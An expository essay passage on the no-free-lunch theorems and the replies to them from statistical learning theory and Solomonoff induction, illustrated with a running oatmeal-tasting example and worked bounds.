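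Wolpert and Macready proved that, averaged over all functions from points to values, every search algorithm performs equally well after any given number of evaluations. The reason is similar to the one for learners. Among the functions that fit the values found so far, each possible value is equally common at any untried point the algorithm might choose next. Every sequence of values therefore occurs on the same number of functions for every algorithm, including random search.

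Wolpert and Macready's most striking example is that hill climbing does no better than hill descending at finding a maximum, averaged across all problems. Suppose four points in a row have whole-number heights from 0 to 9. Both algorithms check the two middle points first and find heights of 3 on the left and 5 on the right. The climber then checks the far right point, next to the higher one, and the descender checks the far left. The two outer heights have 100 possible combinations. The climber finds the higher outer point in 45 of them, the descender does in 45, and they tie in 10.

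Now suppose that neighbouring heights never differ by more than 2, which leaves only 25 combinations. The climber wins in 19, the descender wins in 3, and they tie in 3. Believing that climbers are better therefore means assuming something about which landscapes occur.

Search can still succeed under the theorem. With ten equally common heights, any algorithm has a 90% chance of reaching a point of height 9 within 22 evaluations, however large the space, but no method of choosing the points improves on this.

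Wolpert and Macready concluded that an algorithm's success on a few sample problems is weak evidence of how it will perform on others, and that knowing a problem has structure justifies using an algorithm only if the algorithm reflects that structure. Their example was the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. They thought years of research had produced algorithms matched to the versions of the problem that researchers care about, even though nobody had written down what distinguishes those versions.

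### The exact condition

Four years later, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley (2001) found that when every function in a set is equally likely, all search algorithms tie on every measure of performance if and only if the set is closed under permutation. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, define a set as closed under permutation if shuffling any of its functions' values among the inputs always produces a function that is also in the set.

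One of their small examples is easy to restate with oatmeal. If we ignore smell, there are four kinds of bowl, and the eater searches for a tasty one. The table compares two fixed orders of trying them. The first is cold dull, cold bright, hot dull, hot bright, and the second is the reverse.

| Tasty bowls | Tries needed, first order | Tries needed, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| cold dull only | 1 | 4 |
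| cold bright only | 2 | 3 |
| hot dull only | 3 | 2 |
| hot bright only | 4 | 1 |
| Average of these four | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| both cold bowls | 1 | 3 |
| Average of all five | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The four functions with one tasty bowl form a closed set, since shuffling the labels only moves the tasty bowl. Every search order therefore takes 2.5 tries on average. Adding the function on which both cold bowls are tasty breaks the tie, because the set now lacks that function's shuffled versions, such as the one on which both hot bowls are tasty. Adding all five missing versions restores the tie, and every order then takes 2 tries on average. In *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, Sroka (2026) uses a similar set-up, with algorithms that differ only in their order of evaluation, to study when they stop performing equally on benchmarks.

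Closure is enough because whatever values one fixed search order finds on a function, another order finds on a shuffled version of it, and both versions are in the set. Closure is also necessary. If the set contains a function but not one of its shuffled versions, we can choose two search orders and a score that rewards only one exact sequence of values, so that one order sometimes produces that sequence and the other never does.

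The condition applies to search and does not carry over unchanged to learning. Suppose the eater knows that exactly one of the four bowls is tasty and has tried a bad one. All search orders still tie, but a learner that predicts "not tasty" for the other three bowls makes one mistake, while one that predicts "tasty" for all three makes two.

Streeter (2003) proved a theorem that explains the difference in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result...*. Search algorithms tie exactly when, given the values already seen, all unseen points are equally likely to have any particular value, so no point is a better choice to search next. For learners to tie, the possible labels of each unseen point must also be equally likely.

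Streeter argued that few people would accept the search condition for a problem they cared about. Genetic algorithms, for example, search by recombining and altering strings that have scored well. Under the condition, two strings that share 98% of their material are no more likely to have similar scores than two that share 2%. The condition also implies that if 1,000 samples from one family of strings average 0.7 and 1,000 from another average 0.3, the gap is a coincidence and gives no reason to expect higher scores from the first family next time.

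Streeter also proved that the tie fails if the functions must all be computable by sufficiently short programs. He thought real scoring functions met this condition. A full table of scores for every 500-byte string, at four bytes a score, would take 2⁴⁰⁰⁵ bits, whereas the programs people use to compute such scores might take tens of megabytes. But Schumacher had shown that short descriptions alone do not break the tie, which can hold for sets of highly compressible functions, such as those that take the same value everywhere except at one point. The four functions with one tasty bowl are such a set. Each is easy to describe, but no search method does better than another on average across the four.

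### How rare the tie is

Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*, counted the closed sets. A closed set must contain either all or none of the functions with a given number of tasty bowls. With four kinds of bowl, that number can be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so 2⁵ − 1 = 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of the 16 possible functions are closed. With the original eight kinds of bowl, only 511 of about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ sets are closed. In general, with *N* inputs and *k* labels, 2^*B* − 1 of the 2^(*k*^*N*) − 1 non-empty sets are closed, where *B* is the number of ways to choose *N* items from *N* + *k* − 1.

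These numbers are weaker evidence against the theorem than they look, because the count has the same weakness as the theorem: it treats all sets of functions as equally likely to matter. Igel and Toussaint saw this and asked whether the rare closed sets might be the important ones, but they thought not. In most practical problems some points are neighbours and others are not, and the functions of interest reflect this in some way. For example, the rule that neighbouring heights differ by at most 2 allows the heights 0, 2, 4 and 6 in a row, but shuffling them can put 0 next to 6, which the rule forbids.

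A limit on the number of local minima, points lower than all their neighbours, can have the same effect. If a bowl is tasty exactly when an even number of its three features are present, changing any one feature always changes the taste, so the function has as many local minima as possible. A set that excludes functions this jagged but keeps smoother ones with the same number of tasty bowls is not closed.

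Igel and Toussaint (2004) extended the condition to functions that are not equally likely. Search algorithms tie on average if and only if any two functions that are shuffled versions of each other have the same probability. Marshall and Hinton (2009), in *Beyond No Free Lunch*, call such a distribution block uniform. A distribution picked at random from all possible distributions has probability zero of being block uniform.

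Wolpert and Macready had called the uniform prior "typical" for telling algorithms apart. Their result and Igel and Toussaint's are both true, though they seem to contradict each other. Almost every prior favours some algorithms over others, but these advantages cancel in the average over all priors. Igel and Toussaint's result means that a better-than-random algorithm nearly always exists, but it does not help anyone find it.

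A broken tie also may not make a noticeable difference. Igel and Toussaint wrote that it does not guarantee a free lunch, only the possibility of a "free appetizer". The difference can be just as small in learning. If we remove one of the 256 oatmeal targets, a learner that would have got it entirely wrong now has an average error of 127/255, or 49.8%, and one that would have got it entirely right has an average error of 128/255, or 50.2%. To be useful, an argument that the world is non-uniform has to show that the departure from uniformity is large and in which direction it lies.

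### A version for uneven data

A recent version of the theorem concerns a different uniform distribution. Textbook proofs often use a worst case in which all inputs turn up equally often, and real inputs do not. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, asked what remains if the inputs must be unevenly distributed. They measured unevenness by Rényi entropy, which for an order α other than 1 is

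*H*_α = ln(the sum of *q*^α over all inputs) / (1 − α),

where *q* is the probability of an input. Its exponential, e^*H*, acts as an effective number of inputs. If 1,000 kinds of bowl are equally common, it is 1,000 for every α. If one kind turns up 90% of the time and ten others 1% each, it is about 3.8 for α = 1/2, although there are 11 kinds.

Suzuki and Wang proved that limiting the effective number of inputs does not remove the worst case. Suppose there are two labels, a learner gets at most 1,000 examples, and the effective number of inputs is at most 2,000. Then for some target and some distribution of inputs, the learner's expected error is at least 1/4. In the proof, 2,000 inputs are equally common and the rest have probability zero. The examples cover at most half of the 2,000, and for some target the learner does no better than chance on the others, so its expected error is at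 least 1/2 × 1/2.

Suzuki and Wang add to the older results by showing how much data a learner needs. A learner that must cope with every target needs a number of examples proportional to the effective number of inputs, which may be far below the total number. However, their theorem does not settle the dispute of the 1990s. Wolpert and Schaffer had already allowed some inputs to be more common than others. Their critics objected to weighting all targets equally, and Suzuki and Wang do not answer that objection because they place no limit on the targets.

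They also proved a matching upper bound on the gap between a learner's error on its training examples and its error on new draws from the same source. The bound holds for any deterministic learner that ignores the order of its examples, however large or complicated the learner is. The amount of data that guarantees a small gap also grows roughly in proportion to the effective number, this time of distinct input-label pairs.

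This result concerns new draws, which include cases the learner has already seen, so success on them does not necessarily require generalisation. If *K* cases are equally common, fewer than 1% of new draws are unfamiliar after 5*K* examples, and the bound applies only after many more examples than that. In this case, it mostly covers situations where a learner could do well by memorising. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their theory cannot in practice explain why existing large models succeed, because estimating the Rényi entropy reliably would take far more data than there are possible cases.

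## How learning theory gives guarantees despite the theorems (1996 to 2021)

Suzuki and Wang's upper bound is a recent example of a guarantee, a theorem that success on the training examples will carry over to new cases. Researchers in statistical learning theory have proved such guarantees since the late 1960s, many without any assumption about the target function. Sterkenburg and Grünwald ask how there can be a learning theory at all if the no-free-lunch theorems, by which all learners tie, leave every learner without a formal justification. Their answer depends on what the guarantees cover. A typical one compares a learner with the best function in a class chosen beforehand, but doesn't establish how good that function is.

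### Training error and true error

Statistical learning theory assumes that every training and test example is drawn independently from one unknown probability distribution over inputs and labels. Statisticians call such data "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). A function's true error is the probability that it mislabels a new draw, which may repeat an earlier input. Its training error is the share of training examples it mislabels.

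The simplest learner in this theory is empirical risk minimisation, which returns the function with the lowest training error in a given hypothesis class. Suppose the oatmeal now has 40 yes-or-no features, enough to distinguish about a trillion kinds of bowl, and the class contains every function that depends on at most two of them. There are 780 pairs of features and 16 functions of each pair, so the class has at most 12,480 members.

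If the eater picks one function before trying any bowls, the function's training error is a sample estimate of its true error, like an opinion poll result. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2*n*ε²), where *n* is the number of examples. For 1,000 examples and a margin of 5 percentage points, this bound is about 0.7%.

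But the learner picks its function after seeing the data, choosing the one that looks best. A limit of 0.7% still allows an average of 84 of the 12,480 functions to look at least 5 points better than they are, and the learner may well pick one of these.

### The bound for a finite class

The remedy is to make the margin wide enough to cover every function at once. Before seeing any data, give each function *h* in the class a weight P(*h*), so that the weights add up to at most 1. Then choose an acceptable probability of failure, δ, and allow each function the share δ × P(*h*) of it. Hoeffding's limit equals that share when

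e^(−2*n*ε²) = δ × P(*h*).

Taking logarithms and solving for ε gives each function its own margin:

ε(*h*) = √((ln 1/P(*h*) + ln 1/δ) / 2*n*).

The probability that at least one function exceeds its margin is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, which is at most δ because the weights add up to at most 1. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a true error no greater than its training error plus its margin, and the bound holds for whichever function the learner chooses.

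With equal weights, 12,480 functions, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 7.9 points. In at least 95% of training sets, no function in the class has a true error more than 7.9 points above its training error. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove that the expected true error of empirical risk minimisation exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most the square root of ln |*H*| / (2*n*), where |*H*| is the number of functions. In this example, that bound is 6.9 points.

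The derivation does not depend on the target. The bound is valid for any weights that add up to at most 1, whether or not they reflect anyone's beliefs. The weights determine only which functions get narrow margins.

The bound also fails when the class contains every function of the 40 features, as the no-free-lunch theorems suggest it should. The logarithm of the class's size is then about 760 billion, so the margin falls below 1/2 only after about 1.5 trillion examples, which is more than the number of kinds of bowl.

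### VC dimension

Many useful classes are infinite, so counting their functions does not work. For example, a linear classifier with real-valued features such as temperature can have any real numbers as its weights. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis instead counted the ways a class can label a finite set of inputs. A class shatters a set of inputs if its functions can produce every possible labelling of the set. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters.

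In the original oatmeal task with three features, linear classifiers shatter the four kinds of bowl that have at most one feature present. The threshold sets the label of the bowl with no features, and each weight can then set the label of one other bowl. Linear classifiers cannot shatter any set of five kinds, so their VC dimension is 4. The class of all 256 functions shatters all eight kinds, so its VC dimension is 8.

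VC dimension can differ greatly from the number of adjustable parameters. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, gives Vapnik's example of the curves sin(α*x*), which have one parameter but infinite VC dimension, because a large enough α can make the curve fit any labelling of arbitrarily many suitably placed points.

A class of functions has uniform convergence if, for any margin and confidence level, some fixed number of examples is enough to bring every function's training error within that margin of its true error simultaneously, whatever the distribution. The field's central theorem is that a class of two-label functions has this property if and only if its VC dimension is finite. With *n* examples and confidence 1 − δ, the margin is √((*d* + ln 1/δ) / *n*) up to a constant factor, where *d* is the VC dimension.

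Empirical risk minimisation then picks a function whose true error is within two margins of the lowest in the class, because the training error can be up to one margin too low for the function it picks and up to one margin too high for the best function.

### Structural risk minimisation

A larger class is more likely to contain a good function, but its margin is also wider and may be too wide to be useful. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed structural risk minimisation, which makes this trade-off after seeing the data. It arranges many classes in a sequence and returns the function with the lowest sum of training error and margin. This replaces a restriction bias with a preference bias.

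For the oatmeal, the first class in the sequence could contain the functions that depend on at most one feature, the second those that depend on at most two, and so on up to 40. Suppose each of the 40 classes gets an equal share of the total weight and divides it equally among its functions. With δ = 0.05, the margins are as follows.

| Features used | Functions in the class, at most | Margin with 1,000 examples | Margin with 100,000 examples |
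|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12,480 | 9.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 4 | 6 × 10⁹ | 12.1 points | 1.2 points |
| 6 | 7 × 10²⁵ | 18.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 8 | 9 × 10⁸⁴ | 31.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 1.5 × 10³¹⁷ | 60.7 points | 6.1 points |

Suppose the best function of two features mislabels 20% of the training examples and the best function of four features mislabels 18%. With 1,000 examples, the sums are 29.0% and 30.1%, so the learner returns the function of two features. With 100,000 examples and the same training errors, the sums are 20.9% and 19.2%, so it returns the function of four features.

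Sterkenburg argues that this procedure makes sense even without the belief that the world is simple. An eater who chose the eight-feature class in advance would have a margin of 31.5 points with 1,000 examples. Using the whole sequence cuts this to 9.0 if two features are enough and raises it only to 31.8 if eight are necessary, so the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss.

The argument supports having some sequence of classes, but it works equally well for a sequence in a different order. An eater who described bowls by "mixed" instead of "hot" would count features differently and so give the narrow margins to other functions. Sterkenburg accepts that the theory cannot be used to choose the sequence.

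### The textbook no-free-lunch theorem

Learning theory has its own no-free-lunch theorem. One version, theorem 5.1 in Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), applies when there are two labels and fewer than half as many training examples as inputs. In that case, for every learner there is a distribution on which some function makes no errors, but the learner's true error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the training set.

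The proof first shows that the learner's expected error is at least 1/4 on some target, using the argument that Suzuki and Wang later adapted. The constants 1/8 and 1/7 follow from this. Let *p* be the probability that the error is at least 1/8. Since the error is never more than 1, the expected error is at most *p* + (1 − *p*)/8. This bound must be at least 1/4, so *p* must be at least 1/7.

Wolpert's theorem gives an error of exactly 1/2, averaged over all targets and measured only on unseen inputs. The textbook theorem establishes that each learner has some target on which it does badly. It needs no weighting of targets, so the objections to the uniform average do not apply to it. Its figure is lower, at 1/4, because it also counts seen inputs, which a learner can memorize. Sterkenburg and Grünwald treat the textbook theorem as an instance of their weaker claim that every learner fails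 on some task where another learner succeeds.

That other learner can be empirical risk minimisation with a class that contains the target. If the defeated learner also used empirical risk minimisation, it must have had a different class, because the guarantee ensures that it does almost as well as the best function in its own class. The two theorems are consistent because such a learner fails when no function in its class predicts well, and a guarantee relative to the class cannot prevent that.

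Some learners approach the lowest possible error on every distribution as the data accumulate. Certain versions of the nearest-neighbour method, which labels an input by a vote among the most similar training examples, have this property. But they can converge arbitrarily slowly, so no fixed number of examples is enough to get close to the lowest error on every distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David doubt that the property is worth much, because when the inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a learner that memorises its examples and answers 0 for everything else also has it.

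### Two classes of 361 functions

The guarantees favour small classes, but a great many classes are small. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show the difficulty with arithmetic modulo 19, where only the remainder after division by 19 counts. The inputs and labels are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner sees that the inputs 4, 8 and 11 have the labels 4, 8 and 11 respectively, and must predict the label of 0.

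About 288 quintillion functions fit the three examples, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers. Most people would guess the function *x*, which gives 0, but *x*³ − 4*x*² − 6*x* + 9 also fits and gives 9. It matches the example at 4, for instance, because 64 − 64 − 24 + 9 = −15, which equals 4 modulo 19.

The second function is one of 19⁴ = 130,321 polynomials of degree at most three, but it also belongs to the smaller class of functions *x*³ − 4*x*² + *a*₁*x* + *a*₀. This class has 19² = 361 members, as many as the class of straight lines *a*₁*x* + *a*₀. With equal weights, the finite-class bound is therefore identical for these two classes, with a margin of 21 points after 100 examples. Each class contains exactly one function that fits the three examples, so empirical risk minimisation returns *x* with the class of lines and the cubic with the other.

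If the target is *x*, every function in the cubic class gets at least 16 of the 19 inputs wrong, because its difference from *x* is a cubic polynomial, which is zero for at most 3 of them. If the target is the cubic, every straight line also gets at least 16 wrong. More examples would expose a wrong choice of class, because the training error would rise with the true error. Sterkenburg counts this warning as a benefit of uniform convergence, but it doesn't indicate which class to try next.

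Ebtekar and colleagues built the cubic class to fit the data. The bound requires the learner to choose the class before seeing the examples, so nobody who built it afterwards could claim the guarantee. But anyone who had happened to choose it beforehand could claim the same guarantee as someone who chose the straight lines.

Preferring low-degree polynomials does not work in general either. Ebtekar and colleagues mention the function that is 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the rest. It is easy to describe, but the best straight line gets 9 of its 19 values wrong.

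A learner can hedge by allowing both classes, which raises the margin after 100 examples only from 21.1 to 21.9 points. But it can't hedge by allowing every small class, because together they contain every function.

The symmetry extends beyond this example to any class of two-label functions. For any function *g*, reversing every member's label on the inputs that *g* labels "tasty" produces a new class that shatters exactly the same sets, so it has the same VC dimension. If the old class contained "never tasty", the new one contains *g*, however contrived *g* is. Ebtekar and colleagues show that several other standard measures are also unchanged by this reversal. These measures depend on how much a class can fit, and any function can belong to a class that fits little.

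### Wolpert's objection

In his 2020 chapter, Wolpert argues that without an assumption about targets, such guarantees give no reason to prefer one learner to another. He objects that their measure of error includes inputs the learner has already seen. He also calls it "backwards" to treat the target as given and average over possible training sets, since in practice the training set is known and the target is not.

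One learner can have a lower true error than another without doing better on unseen inputs, because true error also counts seen inputs. For example, two learners both answer "tasty" for every unseen bowl, but one repeats the labels it has seen and the other reverses them. If the labels have no noise, then whatever the target is, the first has a lower true error but the two tie on unseen inputs. Wolpert therefore rejects the argument that, when the inputs vastly outnumber the examples, an advantage over all inputs must carry over to unseen ones.

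Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that true error and off-training-set error are often almost the same. With 40 yes-or-no features, equally common inputs and fewer than a million examples, their expected values differ by less than about one in a million. A tiny advantage over all inputs may still come entirely from memory, as it does for the two learners above, but memory can't explain an advantage of ten percentage points if it accounts for less than one part in a million.

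The objection about averaging is harder to answer. Suppose a coin toss decides the label of each of the trillion kinds of bowl, and all kinds are equally common. Every function of at most two features then almost certainly has a true error between 49.999% and 50.001%. The guarantee still holds, so in at least 95% of training sets of 1,000 examples, no function in the class has a training error below about 42%. But if the eater gets one of the rare training sets on which some function errs only 30% of the time, that function's true error is still about 50%. The guarantee doesn't give the probability, based on that training set, that the true error is lower. Calculating that probability requires a prior over targets.

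This is an old disagreement between Bayesian statisticians, who assign such priors, and frequentists, who judge a method by how often it succeeds over repeated samples. Sterkenburg acknowledges that drawing a conclusion about one training set from the guarantee takes an extra step. For example, one can reason that either the margin held or something improbable happened, or adopt the method as a policy that will rarely mislead. He accepts such guarantees as a justification, but Wolpert does not. No theorem can settle the dispute, because they disagree about what a justification has to provide.

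The coin-toss world also explains how the guarantees can coexist with the original theorems. Empirical risk minimisation comes close to the best function in its class, while a learner that returns the function with the highest training error comes close to the worst. Under the uniform average the two learners must have the same error, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that they can, because the best and worst functions in the class then both have errors of about 1/2. The second learner does better on some targets. But when the margin is narrow and most inputs are unseen, it can do better than both chance and empirical risk minimisation only if every function in the class is nearly useless.

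### The model as a second input

In Wolpert's theorem, a learner is a rule that takes only data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this misdescribes many standard methods, which also take a second input that they call a model. It can be a hypothesis class, a prior or a list of candidate learners. Empirical risk minimisation cannot run without a hypothesis class, nor Bayes's rule without a prior. Such a method has no fixed assumptions about the world to justify, so one can ask only whether it makes good use of the model it is given.

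They borrow this idea from philosophers who reject Hume's premise that all induction relies on a single principle of uniformity. Elliott Sober argued that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but that Hume was wrong to conclude that they all need the same one. A doctor and an astronomer can each rely on what they know about their own subject, without assuming that nature in general is uniform.

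By the standard of good use, the opposed methods are no longer equal. Suppose the best function of at most two features has a true error of 10%. Reversing all its labels gives the worst function, with an error of 90%. With 1,000 examples, empirical risk minimisation has an expected error of at most 16.9%, while the opposite method's is at least 83.1% and approaches 90% as the data grow. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call it "an aberration" to say that the two methods are equally justified.

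The same reasoning applies to cross-validation and anti-cross-validation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald use a simplified procedure that trains *m* candidates on the first half of *n* examples and picks the one with the lowest error on the second half. The chosen candidate's expected true error is at most that of the best candidate plus √(ln *m* / *n*). With 100 candidates and 10,000 examples, the extra term is 2.1 percentage points. Anti-cross-validation picks the candidate with the highest error on the second half, and its expected true error is within the same margin of the worst candidate's. Sterkenburg and Grünwald know of no condition under which anyone could prove a comparable guarantee in favour of anti-cross-validation.

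This is a substantial reply to Wolpert's claim that preferring cross-validation requires an unstated assumption about how the list of candidates relates to the world. For i.i.d. data, we can show that cross-validation comes close to the best candidate without any such assumption. We need an assumption only to show that this is useful, because at least one candidate must be good. The reply is weaker when most inputs have already come up. It doesn't help the eater who has tried six of the eight kinds of bowl and cares only about the other two.

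### What the answer leaves unjustified

Once someone supplies the model, the method and the model together form a rule that maps data to functions, and the original theorems apply to that rule. Anyone with good reason to trust the model therefore has good reason to trust the result, but the guarantee doesn't justify the choice of model. In the modulo-19 example, it supports the person who starts with straight lines and the person who starts with the cubic class equally.

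People usually justify their choice of model by earlier experience. But that experience supports the choice only given further assumptions, which need support in turn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this threatens an endless regress. They add that the regress soon leads to beliefs that nobody reached by machine learning, and conclude that justifying a learner's predictions outright is Hume's original problem of induction.

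The i.i.d. assumption also goes beyond the data. One of the paper's reviewers objected that empirical risk minimisation, with any hypothesis class, presupposes that past evidence is not misleading. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that this is a kind of bias, but they place it in the statement of the learning problem, which includes i.i.d. sampling and so makes the bias provably good. This describes the mathematics fairly, but it leaves Hume's question unanswered, because we can still ask what justifies the i.i.d. assumption. If bread stops nourishing people tomorrow, tomorrow's loaf does not come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Goodman's emeralds also violate the assumption, since every stone in the sample was examined before time *t* and the prediction concerns stones first examined later.

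Method and model are also much less clearly separated in neural networks, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge. A large network can represent so many functions, including ones that fit random labels, that choosing this class assumes almost nothing. Many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and the training procedure tends to find particular ones. The relevant bias therefore comes from the procedure and the class together, and nobody states it in advance as a model.

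In 1996 Wolpert asked how people infer so well in practice, given the theorems and how little they know beforehand. Sterkenburg and Grünwald write that their account does not answer this question. They cite the unexplained success of deep neural networks as evidence that the question is more than philosophical.

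## The reply from short programs (2011 to 2026)

Learning theory leaves the choice of hypothesis class to the user. Some computer scientists think that one choice suits every subject. They include every hypothesis a computer program can produce and give more weight to those produced by shorter programs. Such a learner would still have an inductive bias, but nobody would have to design that bias for a particular subject such as medicine or astronomy.

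### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) illustrates it with two strings of a million binary digits. The first is all ones, and a very short program can print it. The second records a million tosses of a fair coin. It almost certainly has no pattern, so any program that prints it must contain nearly all of it, and its complexity is about a million bits.

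Most strings are like the coin tosses. There are 2^*N* strings of *N* bits, but fewer than 2^(*N*−10) programs shorter than *N* − 10 bits. So fewer than one string in 1,024 can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. We can write a target function as a string of bits by listing the inputs in a fixed order and writing 1 for "tasty" and 0 for "not tasty". The uniform average in the no-free-lunch theorems is therefore almost entirely over functions with no pattern a program could use. Lattimore and Hutter consider such problems no more interesting than predicting coin tosses.

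In 1964 Solomonoff defined a prior based on program length. If a program is written by tossing a fair coin for each bit, then run on a computer that prints its output one bit at a time, the universal prior probability of a string is the chance that the output begins with that string. Each program of *L* bits has probability 2^−*L* of being written this way. If a 100-bit program prints ones forever, a string of a million ones has a probability of at least 2^−100. A typical record of a million coin tosses has a probability of roughly 2^−1,000,000.

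In Solomonoff induction, the learner calculates the probability that the next bit is 1 by taking the prior probability of the sequence so far followed by a 1 and dividing it by the prior probability of the sequence so far. Some programs eventually stop printing, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than 1. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, worked out the rigorous version around 1970.

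### The cost of a mixture

The universal prior is a mixture, or weighted average, of many predictors. Sterkenburg (*Solomonoff Induction*, 2026) and Ebtekar and colleagues both derive a simple limit on how much worse a mixture can do than any one of its members.

They measure performance by log loss. If a predictor gave probability *p* to what then happened, its loss is log₂(1/*p*) bits. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.15 bits. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a predictor's total loss on a sequence *x* is log₂(1/*p*(*x*)), where *p*(*x*) is the probability it gave to the whole sequence.

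Suppose the mixture gives predictor *i* the weight *w*ᵢ, with weights that are all positive and add up to at most 1. Its probability for *x* is the sum of all the terms *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ(*x*). Since no term is negative, the sum is at least as large as any one term. Taking logarithms gives

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of predictor *i* + log₂(1/*w*ᵢ).

The mixture's regret against predictor *i* is the mixture's total loss minus the predictor's. This regret is at most log₂(1/*w*ᵢ) for every sequence of any length.

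For example, suppose someone forecasts whether each day's oatmeal will be tasty by mixing three predictors. The first always gives "tasty" a probability of 50% and has a weight of 1/2. The second always gives it 90%, and the third gives 90% to the opposite of yesterday's taste. The second and third have weights of 1/4 each. If the oatmeal is tasty for 100 days, the second predictor loses 15.2 bits, so the mixture loses at most 17.2 bits, compared with 100 for the first predictor alone.

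Under the universal prior, a predictor with an *L*-bit program has a weight of about 2^−*L*, so the regret against it is at most about *L* bits. If the sequence follows a 100-bit rule, a learner that always guesses the more probable bit makes at most about 100 mistakes, because each mistake adds at least 1 bit of loss. Lattimore and Hutter point out that this limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not when they happen.

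The bound is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems. No predictor has an average log loss below *n* over all sequences of *n* bits, and a predictor that always answers 50% achieves exactly *n*. That predictor has a short program, so the universal mixture's average loss is only slightly higher. But the mixture does far better on the rare sequences that have a pattern.

### Learners under the universal prior

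Lattimore and Hutter asked whether all learners still perform equally well on average when problems are weighted by the universal prior instead of uniformly. Like the critics of the 1990s, they objected that uniform weighting makes training data useless.

Their first result is that learners no longer all have the same expected error. Suppose a learner has seen the labels of all but two of a very large number of inputs. If every label so far is "tasty", it predicts "tasty" for both remaining inputs. Otherwise it predicts either "tasty" for both or "not tasty" for both, whichever has the lower expected error over the other targets. The errors of these two constant answers add up to 1, so the lower one is at most 1/2.

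The gain comes from the target that is "tasty" everywhere. It has a short program, so its probability stays above a fixed δ however many inputs there are. Three other targets agree with it on every tried input. Their probabilities shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows, because only finitely many of the places where a run of ones might end can have substantial prior probability. The learner's expected error is therefore at most (1 − δ)/2 plus a negligible term, which is below 1/2.

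Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", and it is. A single target provides the whole gain. If δ is 1%, the proof guarantees an error of just under 49.5%.

Lattimore and Hutter proved a more useful result about a learner that returns the simplest function consistent with its training set. They assume that something like a coin toss decides which inputs the learner sees. Suppose the learner's function disagrees with the target on many inputs. None of these inputs can be in the training set, because the two functions agree there. Anyone who knew both functions could therefore identify these inputs as unseen and use this to shorten the record of which inputs the learner saw. But a record of coin tosses cannot be shortened much, and both functions are simple, so there cannot be many disagreements.

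If the target has complexity *K*, there are *n* inputs and the learner has seen a small share θ of them, the error is at most about 2*K*/(*n*θ). Suppose 20 yes-or-no features distinguish about a million kinds of bowl, the eater has tried a tenth of them, and the target takes 1,000 bits to describe. A more exact version of the bound, leaving out some constants, limits the error to 1.4%. Lattimore and Hutter put these constants at 100 to 500 bits each, which would raise the limit to roughly 2%. With ten features and 1,024 kinds of bowl, the constants are so large relative to the number of inputs that the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

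The examples must be chosen at random. If bowls are tasty only when hot and the eater has tried only cold ones, the simplest function that fits is "never tasty", which is wrong about every hot bowl.

Wolpert replied that Lattimore and Hutter had only assumed a particular prior and then found differences between learners under that prior. He called this "completely consistent with NFL". He is right, and Lattimore and Hutter accept that assuming simplicity is a bias, but they claim that it is a universal one because it does not favour any style of structured problem over another. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), by Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter, similarly argues that general learning is possible if the world has some structure, and that nobody needs to specify which kind.

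The disagreement is therefore about whether this prior has a better claim than the others. Its critics have raised three main difficulties.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument in 1963 against Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. He proved that no computable method can eventually detect every computable pattern. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof.

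For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it never learns. The first bit of the sequence is one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. Each later bit is chosen the same way, using the predictor's probabilities given the bits so far. The predictor therefore has a log loss of at least 1 bit at every step. The sequence is computable because this procedure is a program, and another predictor that runs the program has no loss.

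Suppose the eater estimates the chance of a tasty bowl as (tasty days so far + 1)/(days so far + 2), a rule that goes back to Laplace. The first estimate is 1/2, and we settle ties by making the bowl bad. The second is 1/3, so the bowl is tasty. The next estimates are 1/2 and 2/5, which give a bad bowl and a tasty one. The bowls alternate forever, and the eater never notices the pattern. Adding a test for alternation would help here, but the same recipe would then produce a different sequence that defeats the improved rule.

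This resembles the weaker no-free-lunch claim that every learner fails in some situation where another succeeds. Putnam's version shows that the claim holds for computable learners even if the world follows a computable rule.

Solomonoff induction can learn every computable sequence, so it cannot be computable. A computer can approximate the universal prior probability of a string by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^−*L* whenever a program of *L* bits prints the string. This approximation never decreases, but a prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities, and the approximate ratio can go up or down. The ratio eventually converges to the correct value, but there is no general way to tell how close it is.

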